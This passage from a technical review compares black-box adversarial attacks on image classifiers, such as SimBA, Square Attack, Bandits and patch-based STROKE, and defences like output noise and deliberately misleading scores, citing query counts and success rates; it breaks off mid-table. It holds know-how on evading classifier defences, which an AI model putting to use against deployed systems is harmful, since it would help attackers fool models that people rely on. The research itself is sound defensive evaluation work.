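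SimBA's lead was much smaller in the targeted tests. The pixel version averaged 7,899 queries and QL needed 2.6 times as many, compared with 17 times as many in the untargeted tests. The other method in the targeted comparison was AutoZOOM, a successor to ZOO that estimates gradients in a compressed version of the picture. It averaged 13,525 queries and succeeded every time, but its average L2 norm was 26.74, against 9.53 for SimBA. The AutoZOOM figures come from its own paper and a different network, Inception v3, which was also harder to attack with SimBA.

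On CIFAR-10, AutoZOOM was the attack that needed fewer queries this time. Guo and colleagues quote an average of 259 queries for AutoZOOM and measured 322 for SimBA, though AutoZOOM's perturbations were again larger, at 3.53 against 2.04. SimBA may have had no advantage in queries because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so an attacker who estimates gradients has far fewer unknowns to measure.

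The most important feature of the 2019 test is that SimBA's perturbation had no size limit. Guo and colleagues stopped the attack after 10,000 draws. With a step of 0.2 and about 73% of pixel directions useful, an attack that used every draw would have reached an L2 norm of about 17. Bandits' average norm of 5.00 suggests that it ran with a limit of 5 and always used the whole allowance. SimBA's average norm was lower because it stopped early on easy pictures, but on hard ones it could keep enlarging the perturbation long after Bandits had to stop.

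An L2 limit of 5 allows 625 accepted steps of 0.2, which take about 1,400 queries in the pixel version and 960 in the wave version. The pixel version averages 1,665 queries, and an attack of that length would end with an L2 norm of about 5.4, above the limit.

### What an L2 limit changes

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images, all with an L2 limit of 5 and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. They used the wave version of SimBA and counted an attack as successful only if the perturbation was within the limit when the label changed. They report the average number of queries for successful attacks only. The last column below, calculated from their figures, also includes failures, counting each as 10,000 queries.

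| Network | Attack | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures as 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 2,320 |
| | SimBA, waves | 35.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 1,732 |
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 1,555 |
| | SimBA, waves | 12.7% | 582 | 1,778 |
| | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 682 |
| VGG-16 | Bandits | 10.2% | 511 | 1,479 |
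| | SimBA, waves | 7.9% | 452 | 1,206 |
| | Square Attack | 0.8% | 377 | 454 |

On Inception v3, SimBA has the lowest average number of queries over successful attacks, but by far the highest failure rate. It reaches the norm limit after roughly 1,000 queries, so its average leaves out the images that would have taken longer. Square Attack keeps its perturbation at the limit from the start and can keep improving it for all 10,000 queries, so its average includes hard images that SimBA never solved.

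To remove this bias, Andriushchenko and colleagues recalculated the averages using only the pictures on which all three attacks succeeded. On Inception v3, SimBA's average barely changed, from 651 to 647 queries, while Square Attack's fell from 1,100 to 352. Square Attack must therefore have averaged well over 2,000 queries on the other Inception v3 pictures on which it succeeded. On the shared pictures, it needed about half as many queries as SimBA on all three networks, with averages of 287 against 563 on ResNet-50 and 217 against 421 on VGG-16.

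Square Attack also ranks first on every network when failures count as 10,000 queries. SimBA ranks behind Bandits on Inception v3 and ResNet-50, but ahead of it on VGG-16. This penalty is too high for SimBA, though, because the attacker can calculate the norm without a query and knows when it has reached the limit. The attacker could stop after about 1,000 queries and use the rest of the budget to restart with a new random order or run a different attack.

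The comparison also uses a step size that doesn't suit the query budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose the wave frequencies for each network but otherwise kept SimBA's default settings. If the step was the usual 0.2, SimBA could use only about a tenth of its 10,000 queries before reaching the perturbation limit. Halving the step would have raised this to about 3,900 queries and, as in the earlier calculation, let the attacker lower the score about twice as far. A smaller step would therefore probably have reduced the failure rates in the table, but SimBA might still have failed more often than Square Attack because it can't revise its earlier steps.

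Under the L2 limit, SimBA, the simplest attack, did worse than a better-designed random search on every network. Compared with Bandits, which estimates gradients, SimBA failed more often on two of the three networks and less often on the third. The size of those gaps depends partly on an untuned setting.

### Random search under an L-infinity limit

Andriushchenko and colleagues left SimBA out of their L-infinity tests, but their results still allow a comparison between plain random search and gradient estimation. One version of Square Attack in their ablation study starts from random noise, changes scattered pixels instead of squares, and gives every value its own random sign. Under the same conditions (ResNet-50, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries), the results were:

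| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 |
| Random search, scattered pixels | 0.0% | 393 | 132 |
| SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |

Random search without any prior about images needed about half as many queries on average as Bandits, even though Bandits uses two priors. The medians were almost equal, so the advantage came from the harder images. The linear model predicts the opposite for SimBA, and the difference is probably because this random search uses the largest allowed perturbation from the first query.

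SignHunter did much better than the plain random search. It divides the picture into coarse blocks, tries changing each block to the upper or lower limit, keeps the changes that help, and then moves to smaller blocks. Its developers describe this as estimating the signs of the gradient, while Andriushchenko and colleagues describe it as a local search. Both descriptions are reasonable, so whether random search or gradient estimation wins more comparisons depends partly on how SignHunter is classified. On all three networks, SignHunter needed between 1.8 and 3 times as many queries on average as Square Attack.

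Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared Square Attack with an attack based on Bayesian optimisation. The Gaussian-process attack in the story about SimBA's origins would belong to the same family. They describe such attacks as competitive only when the query budget is very small, but Square Attack had a higher success rate even within the first 200 queries. The Bayesian attack's figures came from its developers and covered 500 pictures, so the two attacks were not tested under identical conditions.

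### Drift between wrong classes

An untargeted SimBA attack can also fail, however the attacker chooses directions, because it keeps any change that lowers the true class's probability, regardless of which classes gain it. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.60 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", and the attack lowers "cat" to 0.30. If all the lost probability goes to "dog", the label flips. If it spreads evenly over the hundreds of other ImageNet classes, "dog" stays near 0.20 and the label stays "cat".

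Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, call this class drift and propose a remedy. The attack begins as usual. After a few iterations, the attacker checks which wrong class has the highest score and targets that class for the rest of the attack. The method needs no gradients or second model, only the ranking of the classes.

They tested it in May 2026 on five networks, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Each figure below is the attack's success rate on 100 pictures. Because Square Attack's usual margin loss already takes the strongest rival class into account, they replaced it with an objective that considers only the true class.

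| Network | SimBA | SimBA, early target | Square | Square, early target | Bandits | Bandits, early target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77 | 78 | 100 | 100 | 47 | 46 |
| ResNet-18 | 85 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 37 | 35 |
| VGG-16 | 84 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 49 | 41 |
| ResNet-50 | 43 | 70 | 81 | 94 | 25 | 24 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46 | 52 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 24 |

Choosing a target class after a few iterations raised SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 from 43% to 70%. In an idealised version, Tariolle and Yger first ran the untargeted attack to see which wrong class it ended in, then aimed at that class from the start. This also reached 70%, so guessing the class after a few iterations worked as well as knowing it in advance.

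With 100 pictures, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. A gain of 27 points on the same pictures is far too large to be chance, and it held up in a repeat of the ResNet-50 test with five random seeds and a larger budget. The smaller differences in the table, including the drop for Bandits on VGG-16, are much less certain.

The choice of class strongly affects success. When Tariolle and Yger picked a random wrong class instead of the leading one, SimBA's success rate on ResNet-50 fell to 14% and Square Attack's to 53%, well below the rates of the ordinary untargeted attacks. A random class usually starts with almost no probability, so the attack becomes as hard as a targeted one.

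With SimBA, the attacker can choose a target class without first running a few untargeted iterations. In every ResNet-50 run, the leading wrong class when the attack switched to a target was the class that had ranked second for the unaltered picture. Targeting that class from the first step succeeded on 79% of the pictures, compared with 80% when the attacker waited. Nearly all of the improvement can therefore be had with a one-line change to the SimBA loop, which accepts a step if it raises the runner-up's probability. Square Attack changes the class ranking more, and waiting five iterations raised its success rate by about 3 percentage points.

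Much of SimBA's weakness on ResNet-50 thus came from a poor objective rather than a lack of gradient information. The results for Square Attack support this. With a budget of 15,000 iterations, it succeeded on 85.0% of images against ResNet-50 when its objective used only the true class, 98.0% with an early target, and 98.7% with its usual margin loss. Adding an early target to the margin loss made no difference.

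Tariolle and Yger argue that using the margin loss in SimBA wouldn't fully substitute for their method, because the attacker would need the scores of the true class and the highest-scoring other class at every step. But a SimBA attacker who sees all the class scores already has both numbers after each query, so calculating the margin would require no extra queries. The study did not test SimBA with the margin loss. Their method would have a clearer advantage where the attacker can see the order of the classes but not the scores.

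Tariolle and Yger also measured the cosine of the angle between SimBA's perturbation and the idealised attack's. It was 0.17 for the ordinary attack and 0.87 for the attack with an early target. They take this as evidence that the early target redirects the search. Some of the agreement is expected, however, because two runs with the same target and random seed would try the same directions in the same order and keep mostly the same ones.

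Drift doesn't explain all of SimBA's failures. On AlexNet, SimBA failed on 23 of the 100 pictures, and the idealised version failed on 22. On ViT-B/16, the idealised version did only 6 points better. SimBA also remained well behind Square Attack on every network, although Square Attack ran without its margin loss. The L-infinity limit is a likely cause, because SimBA was designed to keep the L2 norm small. Its success rate on ResNet-50 was 98% with no limit, 87% with an L2 limit of 5, and 43% under the L-infinity limit.

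The table isn't enough to tell whether SimBA is better than Bandits, partly because SimBA had a larger query budget. Tariolle and Yger allowed 10,000 iterations for SimBA and 5,000 for Bandits. A SimBA iteration takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average, so SimBA could use up to about 15,000 queries. They count a Bandits iteration as one query, which would limit Bandits to 5,000 queries, but the attack as Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry describe it takes two queries per iteration, which would allow 10,000. Bandits succeeded on 25% of ResNet-50 pictures here, compared with 98.6% in the 2020 test, where the L-infinity limit was 0.05. The smaller limit and budget here would lower its success rate, but such a large fall suggests that its settings may also have been wrong for this test.

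Tariolle and Yger repeated the experiment on two adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of the pictures and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, and choosing a target made no significant difference to either. On the larger network, all but 9 or 10 of the 50 pictures either flipped within 100 iterations or never flipped. A better objective could save an attack that would otherwise run out of time on those 9 or 10, but with so few pictures, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

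### Simple shapes against elaborate patches

The attacks described so far all spread small changes across a picture. An attacker can instead make a few visible changes that cover little of it. Usually only the area is limited, and the attacker may paint the affected pixels any colour. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) compared a simple attack of this kind with three more elaborate ones.

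STROKE covers parts of the picture with thin, coloured rectangles that look like scratches. In the main untargeted tests, each one is 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack has two phases:

1. The attacker draws 25 rectangles with random positions, angles and colours, queries the model with each one added to the picture, and keeps the one that lowers the true class's probability most. They repeat this until the rectangles cover about 1% or 2% of the picture.
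2. The attacker removes one rectangle, tries 25 random replacements, and keeps a replacement only if it improves on the original. They then do the same with the next rectangle, until the label changes or the budget runs out.

For a 224-by-224 picture, 2% is about 1,000 pixels, or 21 non-overlapping rectangles. The first phase therefore takes a little over 500 queries for a typical picture that it doesn't solve.

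The competing methods were IMPACT, which evolves several irregular patches at once; Patch-RS, which uses random search to design a single patch; and TPA, which uses reinforcement learning to place textured patches. The success rates below are for areas of about 2% of the image and a budget of 10,000 queries. Gupta and colleagues copied the competing methods' figures from the paper that introduced IMPACT.

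| Network | Goal | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS | TPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | untargeted | 98.4% | 96.4% | 93.6% | 57.0% |
| | targeted | 43.0% | 57.8% | 20.0% | 15.4% |
| VGG-16 | untargeted | 100% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 59.8% |
| | targeted | 80.0% | 35.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | untargeted | 95.2% | 95.0% | 91.8% | 55.2% |
| | targeted | 70.8% | 48.2% | 17.8% | 13.6% |

STROKE matched or beat the elaborate methods in every untargeted test. In targeted attacks, it was far ahead on two networks but clearly behind IMPACT on ResNet-50. It also trailed IMPACT in targeted attacks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, succeeding on 80.8% of the images compared with IMPACT's 90.1%.

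The area limit was not the same for all the attacks. Gupta and colleagues compare the 2% threshold with the average coverage of the whole batch, including pictures STROKE has already solved. Solved pictures stop receiving rectangles and hold the average down, so the unsolved ones can go well above 2%. For example, if 90 of 100 pictures are solved with 0.5% of their area covered, the average reaches 2% only when the other ten have 15.5% covered, unless a separate cap on the number of rectangles stops the attack first. Gupta and colleagues call 1% and 2% "nominal" settings and acknowledge that the rival attacks had their own area limits. Which attack has the higher success rate depends on the hard pictures, where STROKE may have exceeded the nominal limit, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence. The 45-point difference in targeted attacks on VGG-16 is harder to explain this way,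 but we can't be sure without the coverage of individual pictures.

Gupta and colleagues also reran IMPACT and Patch-RS on ResNet-50 with the same pictures, hardware and way of counting queries, though still with different area rules:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries, failures as 10,000 | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
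| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

STROKE and IMPACT used almost the same number of queries, but IMPACT took 100 times as long because of the attacker's own computing, which query counts don't include. How much this matters depends on where the target model runs. In this test it ran on the attacker's graphics card and answered almost at once. If each query took a tenth of a second over a network, STROKE would need about 80 seconds per picture, IMPACT about 106, and Patch-RS about 156.

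The second phase of STROKE lets the attacker replace a bad choice, which SimBA can't do. In a test on ResNet-50 with slightly shorter rectangles, adding this phase raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% with the area set to 1%, and from 95.6% to 99.4% at 2%. The gain was larger at 1%, as one would expect if each rectangle matters more when the area is smaller. But the version without replacement stopped when the first phase ended, so it also used fewer queries, and the test can't show how much of the gain came from replacing rectangles and how much from searching longer.

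The exact shape seems to matter little. Circles and ellipses of about the same area succeeded on 95% to 98% of the pictures against both ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and against ViT-B/16 they needed about 30% fewer queries than the rectangles. Colour made more difference. When all the rectangles were white, success against ResNet-50 fell from 98.4% to 95.2%, and the average number of queries rose from 796 to 1,125.

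IMPACT's patches may work better than STROKE's thin lines in the physical world. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed altered pictures with a phone from a fixed distance of 20 centimetres and classified the photographs. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and IMPACT's from 85% to 52%. Thin lines are probably easier for a camera to blur than larger patches.

### Comparisons across many attacks

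A paper that introduces a new attack usually compares it with only a few others, and its authors have more reason to tune their own method than the others. Zheng and colleagues reduced this problem by putting 29 query-based attacks into a common framework. They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, in targeted and untargeted versions and under both norms, for a total of 988 evaluations of score-based attacks and 630 of label-only ones.

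Among the score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best random-search method and SignHunter the best gradient-estimation method. Attacks that combine queries with a surrogate model were the strongest group overall. MCGAttack came first in both targeted and untargeted attacks, with PRGF, the attack by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, close behind. Before 2022, most new methods had improved either the success rate or the number of queries at the expense of the other, but the newer surrogate-based attacks improved both.

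MCGAttack, PRGF and two similar attacks also kept high success rates under very tight norm limits, where SimBA and other attacks without a prior should have the most trouble.

The label-only results were similar. CISA, which uses a surrogate model to approximate the target's gradient, was the best attack in all four combinations of goal and norm. Among attacks that used only queries to the target, the per-image results for untargeted L-infinity attacks on ResNet-50 fell into two separate bands, with random search needing fewer queries than gradient estimation.

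These rankings compare complete attacks, which differ in much more than whether they use a surrogate. A cleaner test would add a surrogate to one attack and leave everything else unchanged. Suya and colleagues came close to this with the older attack mentioned earlier, which no longer performed worse once it also had a surrogate. In that case, at least, the surrogate mattered more than the difference between the two search methods.

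The benchmark has its own weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both norms, although some were designed for only one, so an attack can rank low because it was tested under the wrong norm. The target models also all classify ordinary photographs, for which surrogate models are easy to find.

The benchmark also helps show whether the other experiments used enough pictures. Zheng and colleagues drew five sets of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with one picture from each class in every set. Success rates and query counts barely changed between sets, but results for individual pictures varied a great deal, even within a class. Tests with 1,000 pictures, like those of Guo and colleagues and Andriushchenko and colleagues, are therefore large enough, but chance could have affected the target-selection study more because it used only 100 pictures per network.

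Some pictures were hard for every attack. Zheng and colleagues plotted the decision boundaries around pictures and found that the hard ones lay far from any other class, while the easy ones had several nearby. This supports the intuition behind SimBA that the direction need not be chosen carefully when the boundary is near. Two attacks can therefore perform equally well on easy pictures and very differently on the rest, as SimBA and Square Attack did on Inception v3.

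The choice of network also affects the results. Most attacks in the benchmark did worse against ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, two newer designs, than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Comparisons that use only the older networks therefore make black-box attacks look more efficient than they would be against many current networks. But a network's design doesn't determine how hard it is to attack. In Tariolle and Yger's test, Square Attack fooled ViT-B/16 on every picture and ResNet-50 on only 81%.

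Suya and colleagues explain that results from separate papers are difficult to combine because the papers make different assumptions. They classified 164 attacks by whether the attacker can query the model interactively, what the model returns, and the amount and quality of relevant data the attacker has, and recorded whether the attacker could use ready-made models. Earlier surveys had ranked attacks by the figures in the original papers despite differences on all these points. The 2019 SimBA table has a mild form of this problem because it lists label-only and score-based attacks together.

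Suya and colleagues base their warning about running time on experiments with transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes adversarial examples entirely on a surrogate model. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of iterations, but an iteration can take much longer in one attack than in another. When Suya and colleagues gave each attack the same amount of time instead, the faster ones could run more iterations, and some reached notably higher success rates. Hybrid attacks also compute gradients on a surrogate, so an attack that makes few queries can still require a lot of local computation, as IMPACT did.

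## How the attacks fare against defended models

Most of the comparisons so far used undefended models. A defender can make the model's gradients uninformative, return imprecise or false scores, or flag users who keep sending similar images. These defences don't consistently weaken simple attacks more than sophisticated ones. How much an attack changes the score with each query often matters more than whether it is simple.

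### Misleading gradients

A model can defeat gradient-based attacks and still be easy to fool. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the picture. Raising a pixel from 0.30 to 0.31 has no effect, so the gradient there is zero, but raising it to 0.60 turns it white. The gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker how to change the picture, even though an adversarial example may be close by. This problem, called gradient masking, can also arise by accident during training. Random search seems like an obvious way around it because it never computes a gradient.

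Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several attacks on a network with this problem. The network classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel grey pictures. Its developers had trained it to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, but the test used an L2 limit, and earlier researchers had found the network's gradients misleading under that kind of limit. The white-box attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the exact gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the limit. The black-box attacks had 10,000 queries per picture. The figures are the percentage of digits the network still classified correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

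| Attack | How it chooses changes | L2 limit 2.0 | L2 limit 2.5 | L2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | exact gradient | 79.6 | 69.2 | 57.6 |
| PGD, 100 runs | exact gradient | 59.8 | 36.0 | 12.7 |
| SignHunter | signs of whole blocks | 95.9 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| SimBA | random search | 87.6 | 75.8 | 58.1 |
| Bandits | gradient estimation | 80.1 | 32.4 | 12.5 |
| Square Attack | random search | 16.7 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

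SimBA did slightly worse than a single run of the white-box attack, even though it computes no gradients. It still depends on the local slope because its loop rejects any step too small to change the score, as happens with a decision tree. In the rounding example, a step of 0.2 would never turn a dark background pixel white. Training had made the real network insensitive to changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, which is more than SimBA's usual step.

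SignHunter's result supports this explanation. Under an L2 limit of 2.5, it changes each of the 784 pixels by about 0.09, well within the range the network was trained for, and it failed on nearly every digit. The same limit allows switching six pixels from black to white. Square Attack's L2 version can make large local changes like these and correct bad ones. Bandits also relies on local slopes, but it changes the image in every round, whether or not the last change helped. This probably lets it cross flat regions where SimBA gets stuck.

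In this test, gradient estimation beat the simplest random search at every size, and a better-designed random search beat both. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar advantage for Square Attack against two training methods, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the network's raw scores, and logit squeezing penalises large scores. On MNIST, accuracy under the two defences was 62.4% and 70.6% after one run of PGD, 33.3% and 37.3% after Bandits, and 6.1% and 2.6% after Square Attack. PGD needed up to 10,000 restarts to match Square Attack. The results on CIFAR-10 were closer, and SignHunter did slightly better than Square Attack against logit pairing.

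Square Attack's resistance to masking also makes it useful to defenders. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if a black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one, the white-box result overstated the model's robustness. Croce and Hein, who co-wrote Square Attack, therefore included it as the only black-box attack in AutoAttack, a suite for testing defences. It outperformed the suite's white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models they evaluated.

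Square Attack can also come close to the best white-box attacks on well-trained models, though it needs many queries to do so. Under the L-infinity limit of 0.3 that the MNIST network was trained for, it reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result at the time. On a second robust network, it reduced accuracy to 92.58%, beating the previous record of 93.33%. These runs used up to 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries for an image whose classification never changed. That is practical for someone testing their own model, but probably not for an attacker who pays for each query.

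The tests don't show how well SimBA could do against masking, because its performance depends heavily on step size. A step larger than 0.3 would take each changed pixel outside the range that the network learned to ignore. Square Attack, by contrast, had settings chosen for these models, with first squares covering 80% of the picture in the robust-model tests and 30% in the logit tests, instead of the usual 5%. But SimBA also trailed Square Attack by a wide margin on the adversarially trained ImageNet networks in the 2026 target-selection study, so its deficit isn't limited to digits.

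### Noise that hides small improvements

A defender can also leave the model alone and make its answers unreliable. Suppose a change truly lowers the score by $\Delta$, and each reading of the score contains independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The attacker compares two readings, so the difference has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt2$, and they make the right choice with probability

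$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the change is 0.001 and the noise is 0.01, this is about 53%, hardly better than tossing a coin. A change of 0.02 under the same noise would give 92%. Averaging also helps, but slowly. To be right 90% of the time about the change of 0.001, the attacker would need to average about 330 readings of each picture.

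SimBA has a further problem, because the attacker compares each new picture with the stored reading of the last one they accepted. They are more likely to accept a picture when its reading happens to be too low. If the stored reading is 0.02 below the true score, a change that lowers the true score by 0.001 has only a 3% chance of beating it, and a useless change has a 2% chance, so the search nearly stops. The attacker can query the current picture again before each comparison, but this takes more queries.

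Noise hurts gradient estimation differently, because dividing by a short probe length magnifies it. With ZOO's probes of 0.0001, noise of 0.01 in a score that ranges from 0 to 1 produces an error of about 71 in each slope. But the attacker doesn't need each measurement to be accurate, because errors in different directions partly cancel when the attacker combines many measurements.

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added noise to the returned probabilities and tested ZOO and NES. The noise significantly reduced ZOO's success rate, even when the attacker averaged repeated readings and ran twice as many iterations. The paper attributes part of this to the logarithm in the attack's objective. The average of many noisy logarithms differs from the logarithm of the average, so the estimate stays biased however many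 readings the attacker takes. An attacker who averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm would avoid most of this bias. The experiments didn't test random search, so they don't establish which kind of attack the noise hurts more.

#### Adding the noise to the picture

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested both kinds. Their defence adds fresh Gaussian noise to every picture before the model classifies it. They also fine-tuned the model on noisy pictures so that they could use stronger noise without losing much accuracy. They let the attackers adapt by lengthening their probes or enlarging their squares, and by averaging up to ten readings. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 10,000 queries per picture. Apart from the first row, the figures are the percentage of pictures on which the attack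 failed.

| | No defence | Noise 0.02 | Fine-tuning and noise 0.05 | Adversarial training | Adversarial training and noise 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered pictures | 74.9 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 61.6 | 58.2 |
| SimBA (random search) | 28.1 | 61.2 | 76.2 | 65.1 | 95.3 |
| Square Attack (random search) | 0.0 | 10.1 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 38.6 |
| NES (gradient estimation) | 0.0 | 24.5 | 42.1 | 72.4 | 86.4 |
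| Bandits (gradient estimation) | 2.0 | 53.6 | 60.3 | 41.6 | 81.0 |

Noise of 0.02 lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. It raised SimBA's failure rate by 33 points and Square Attack's by only 10, although both use random search. Of the two gradient estimators, Bandits' failure rate rose by 52 points and NES's by 25. One likely reason for this gap is that NES combines 50 queries before each step, while Bandits uses two.

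The linear model from earlier explains the gap between SimBA and Square Attack. On a linear score with gradient $g$, noise of 0.02 in every colour value shifts the score randomly, with a standard deviation of $0.02\,\|g\|_2$. In a 224-by-224 colour picture, a pixel step of 0.2 typically shifts the score by about $0.0004\,\|g\|_2$, 50 times less than the noise does, so SimBA's attacker would choose correctly only about 51% of the time. Square Attack's first squares are 50 pixels wide and change about half of the colour values inside them by 0.1. Even if neighbouring gradients were unrelated, this would shift the score by about $0.016\,\|g\|_2$, and the attacker would choose correctly about 71% of the time. The small squares late in the attack are much more vulnerable to the noise, but many pictures change class before then.

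The same calculation suggests when averaging should help. On ImageNet, ten readings are far too few to make a pixel step stand out from the noise. On CIFAR-10 each step is a larger part of the total, because the pictures are much smaller. Qin and colleagues tested averaging with the query budget fixed at 10,000:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, one reading | CIFAR-10, ten readings | ImageNet, one reading | ImageNet, ten readings |
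|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 65.0% | 39.6% | 89.1% | 86.9% |
| Square Attack | 30.1% | 12.1% | 35.3% | 17.1% |
| NES | 48.4% | 44.3% | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Bandits | 69.6% | 54.3% | 60.4% | 49.0% |

These are again failure rates. Averaging helped SimBA a lot on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNet, which matches the calculation. It made NES slightly worse on ImageNet, because taking ten readings per probe left NES with a tenth as many steps. With ten times the query budget, NES still failed on 69.1% of the pictures.

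In the averaging test, NES used probes of 0.001, much smaller than the noise. Longer probes would have countered the noise better. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when both the probes and the noise were 0.01. A defender who tests only the attack's default settings will therefore overestimate how well weak noise protects a model. Probes that are too long also weaken the attack, because the score changes nonlinearly. On ImageNet, lengthening them from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

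Qin and colleagues also give a theorem for random search. It bounds the probability that noise of size $\nu$ reverses the attacker's choice:

$$P(\text{wrong choice})\le\frac{2L\nu\sqrt d}{|\Delta|},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the score can change. The formula correctly suggests that strong noise and small steps favour the defender, but it doesn't guarantee any protection, because it says only that errors are no more common than this. For Square Attack's first squares in the example above, the bound is nearly 1,000, and a probability can never exceed 1 anyway.

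The experiments are better evidence than the theorem because the attackers adapted to the defence. But the comparison between SimBA and the other attacks is uneven, since SimBA had an L2 limit of 5 and the others had an L-infinity limit of 0.05. SimBA's settings may also have been poor, because its failure rate without any defence was more than twice the 12.7% that Andriushchenko and colleagues measured on ResNet-50 with the same limit and budget.

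### Scores that mislead on purpose

Noise can change the predicted label of an innocent user's picture. A defender can avoid this by changing the scores after the model has chosen a label and keeping that label on top. One such defence from 2022, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes an attacker's progress look like failure. In its linear version, when the true margin falls from 5 to 4, the margin the attacker sees rises from 1 to 2. These margins can exceed 1 because they use the network's raw scores, before it converts them to probabilities. An attacker who knows about the defence can keep the changes that raise the visible margin. In a later version, the visible margin rises over some stretches and falls over others as the true margin shrinks, but the attacker can switch between keeping changes that raise it and keeping changes that lower it whenever the search gets stuck.

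Fu, Guo and Luo tried to mislead both rules at once in *Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026). Their defence divides the margin into intervals 6 units wide, and each interval into narrow bands. The displayed margin alternates between high and low from one band to the next. As the true margin falls, the displayed margin falls within the high bands and rises within the low ones.

For example, a true margin of 9.0 appears as 9.90. If the attacker lowers it to 8.8, it appears as 6.96, so they accept the change. Lowering it further to 8.7 gives a reading of 9.69, and 8.6 gives 7.02, both of which look worse than 6.96. The attacker now has to get the true margin below 6 in a single step to see an improvement. An attacker who looks for higher readings runs into the same problem in the other bands.

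Fu and colleagues tested four acceptance rules with Square Attack, under an L-infinity limit of 0.05 and a budget of 2,500 queries. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that an undefended WideResNet-50 classified correctly. The figures are the percentage of these images that the network still classified correctly after the attack.

| Attacker's rule | No defence | Input noise 0.02 | AAA, linear | AAA, later version | Dashed Line |
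|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep apparent improvements | 1.6 | 53.3 | 73.4 | 52.4 | 72.3 |
| Reverse the rule when stuck | 5.9 | 55.7 | 22.2 | 36.8 | 71.9 |
| Also keep half of the worse changes | 36.4 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Keep worse changes less often over time | 58.1 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 55.9 | 60.9 |

Reversing the rule broke the linear version of AAA but did much less damage to the Dashed Line Defense. Simulated annealing, the last rule, was the most effective against the new defence, and it still left 60.9% of the pictures correctly classified. But this rule is weak even against the undefended network, where it left 58.1% correct, because early on the attacker accepts most changes that set the attack back. The test therefore shows only that these four rules don't get past the defence, and a rule designed around its bands might do better.

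Fu and colleagues proved that ordinary random search rarely succeeds against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries, provided the true margin starts at 6 or more and no step changes it much. If a step could change the margin by at most 0.5 and both kinds of band were equally likely, the success rate would be at most about 0.05%. Square Attack succeeded on almost 30% of the pictures, so those conditions don't hold for many of them. SimBA takes smaller steps and fits the conditions better, which suggests it would do worse than Square Attack. Fu and colleagues tested neither SimBA nor gradient estimation, because Square Attack had ranked as the strongest score-based attack, and because Bandits and SignHunter were too weak in early trials to be informative.

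The paper recommends the fixed version over the randomised one because an attacker can repeat a query to the randomised version until it returns two different answers, and the higher answer always comes from the reliable kind of band. If the two answers are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (the paper gives five).

The defence leaves accuracy unchanged but can make the confidence scores useless. A true margin of 5.9 can appear as 0.03. If only two classes mattered, the user would see a confidence of about 51% instead of 99.7%.

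#### Steering the attacker with the model's own gradient

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) presents a defence that alters the scores more selectively. For every query, the defender uses the model's real gradients to find scores that would lead an attacker away from the most damaging direction. The top class stays the same, and the changes to all the probabilities should add up to no more than 0.5. The defence is deterministic, so repeating a query gives the same answer.

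They compared Bandits with Square Attack on CIFAR-10. The network was a ResNet-18, and each attack had only 1,000 queries. These are success rates:

| Defence | Accuracy lost | Bandits, L-infinity | Square, L-infinity | Bandits, L2 | Square, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
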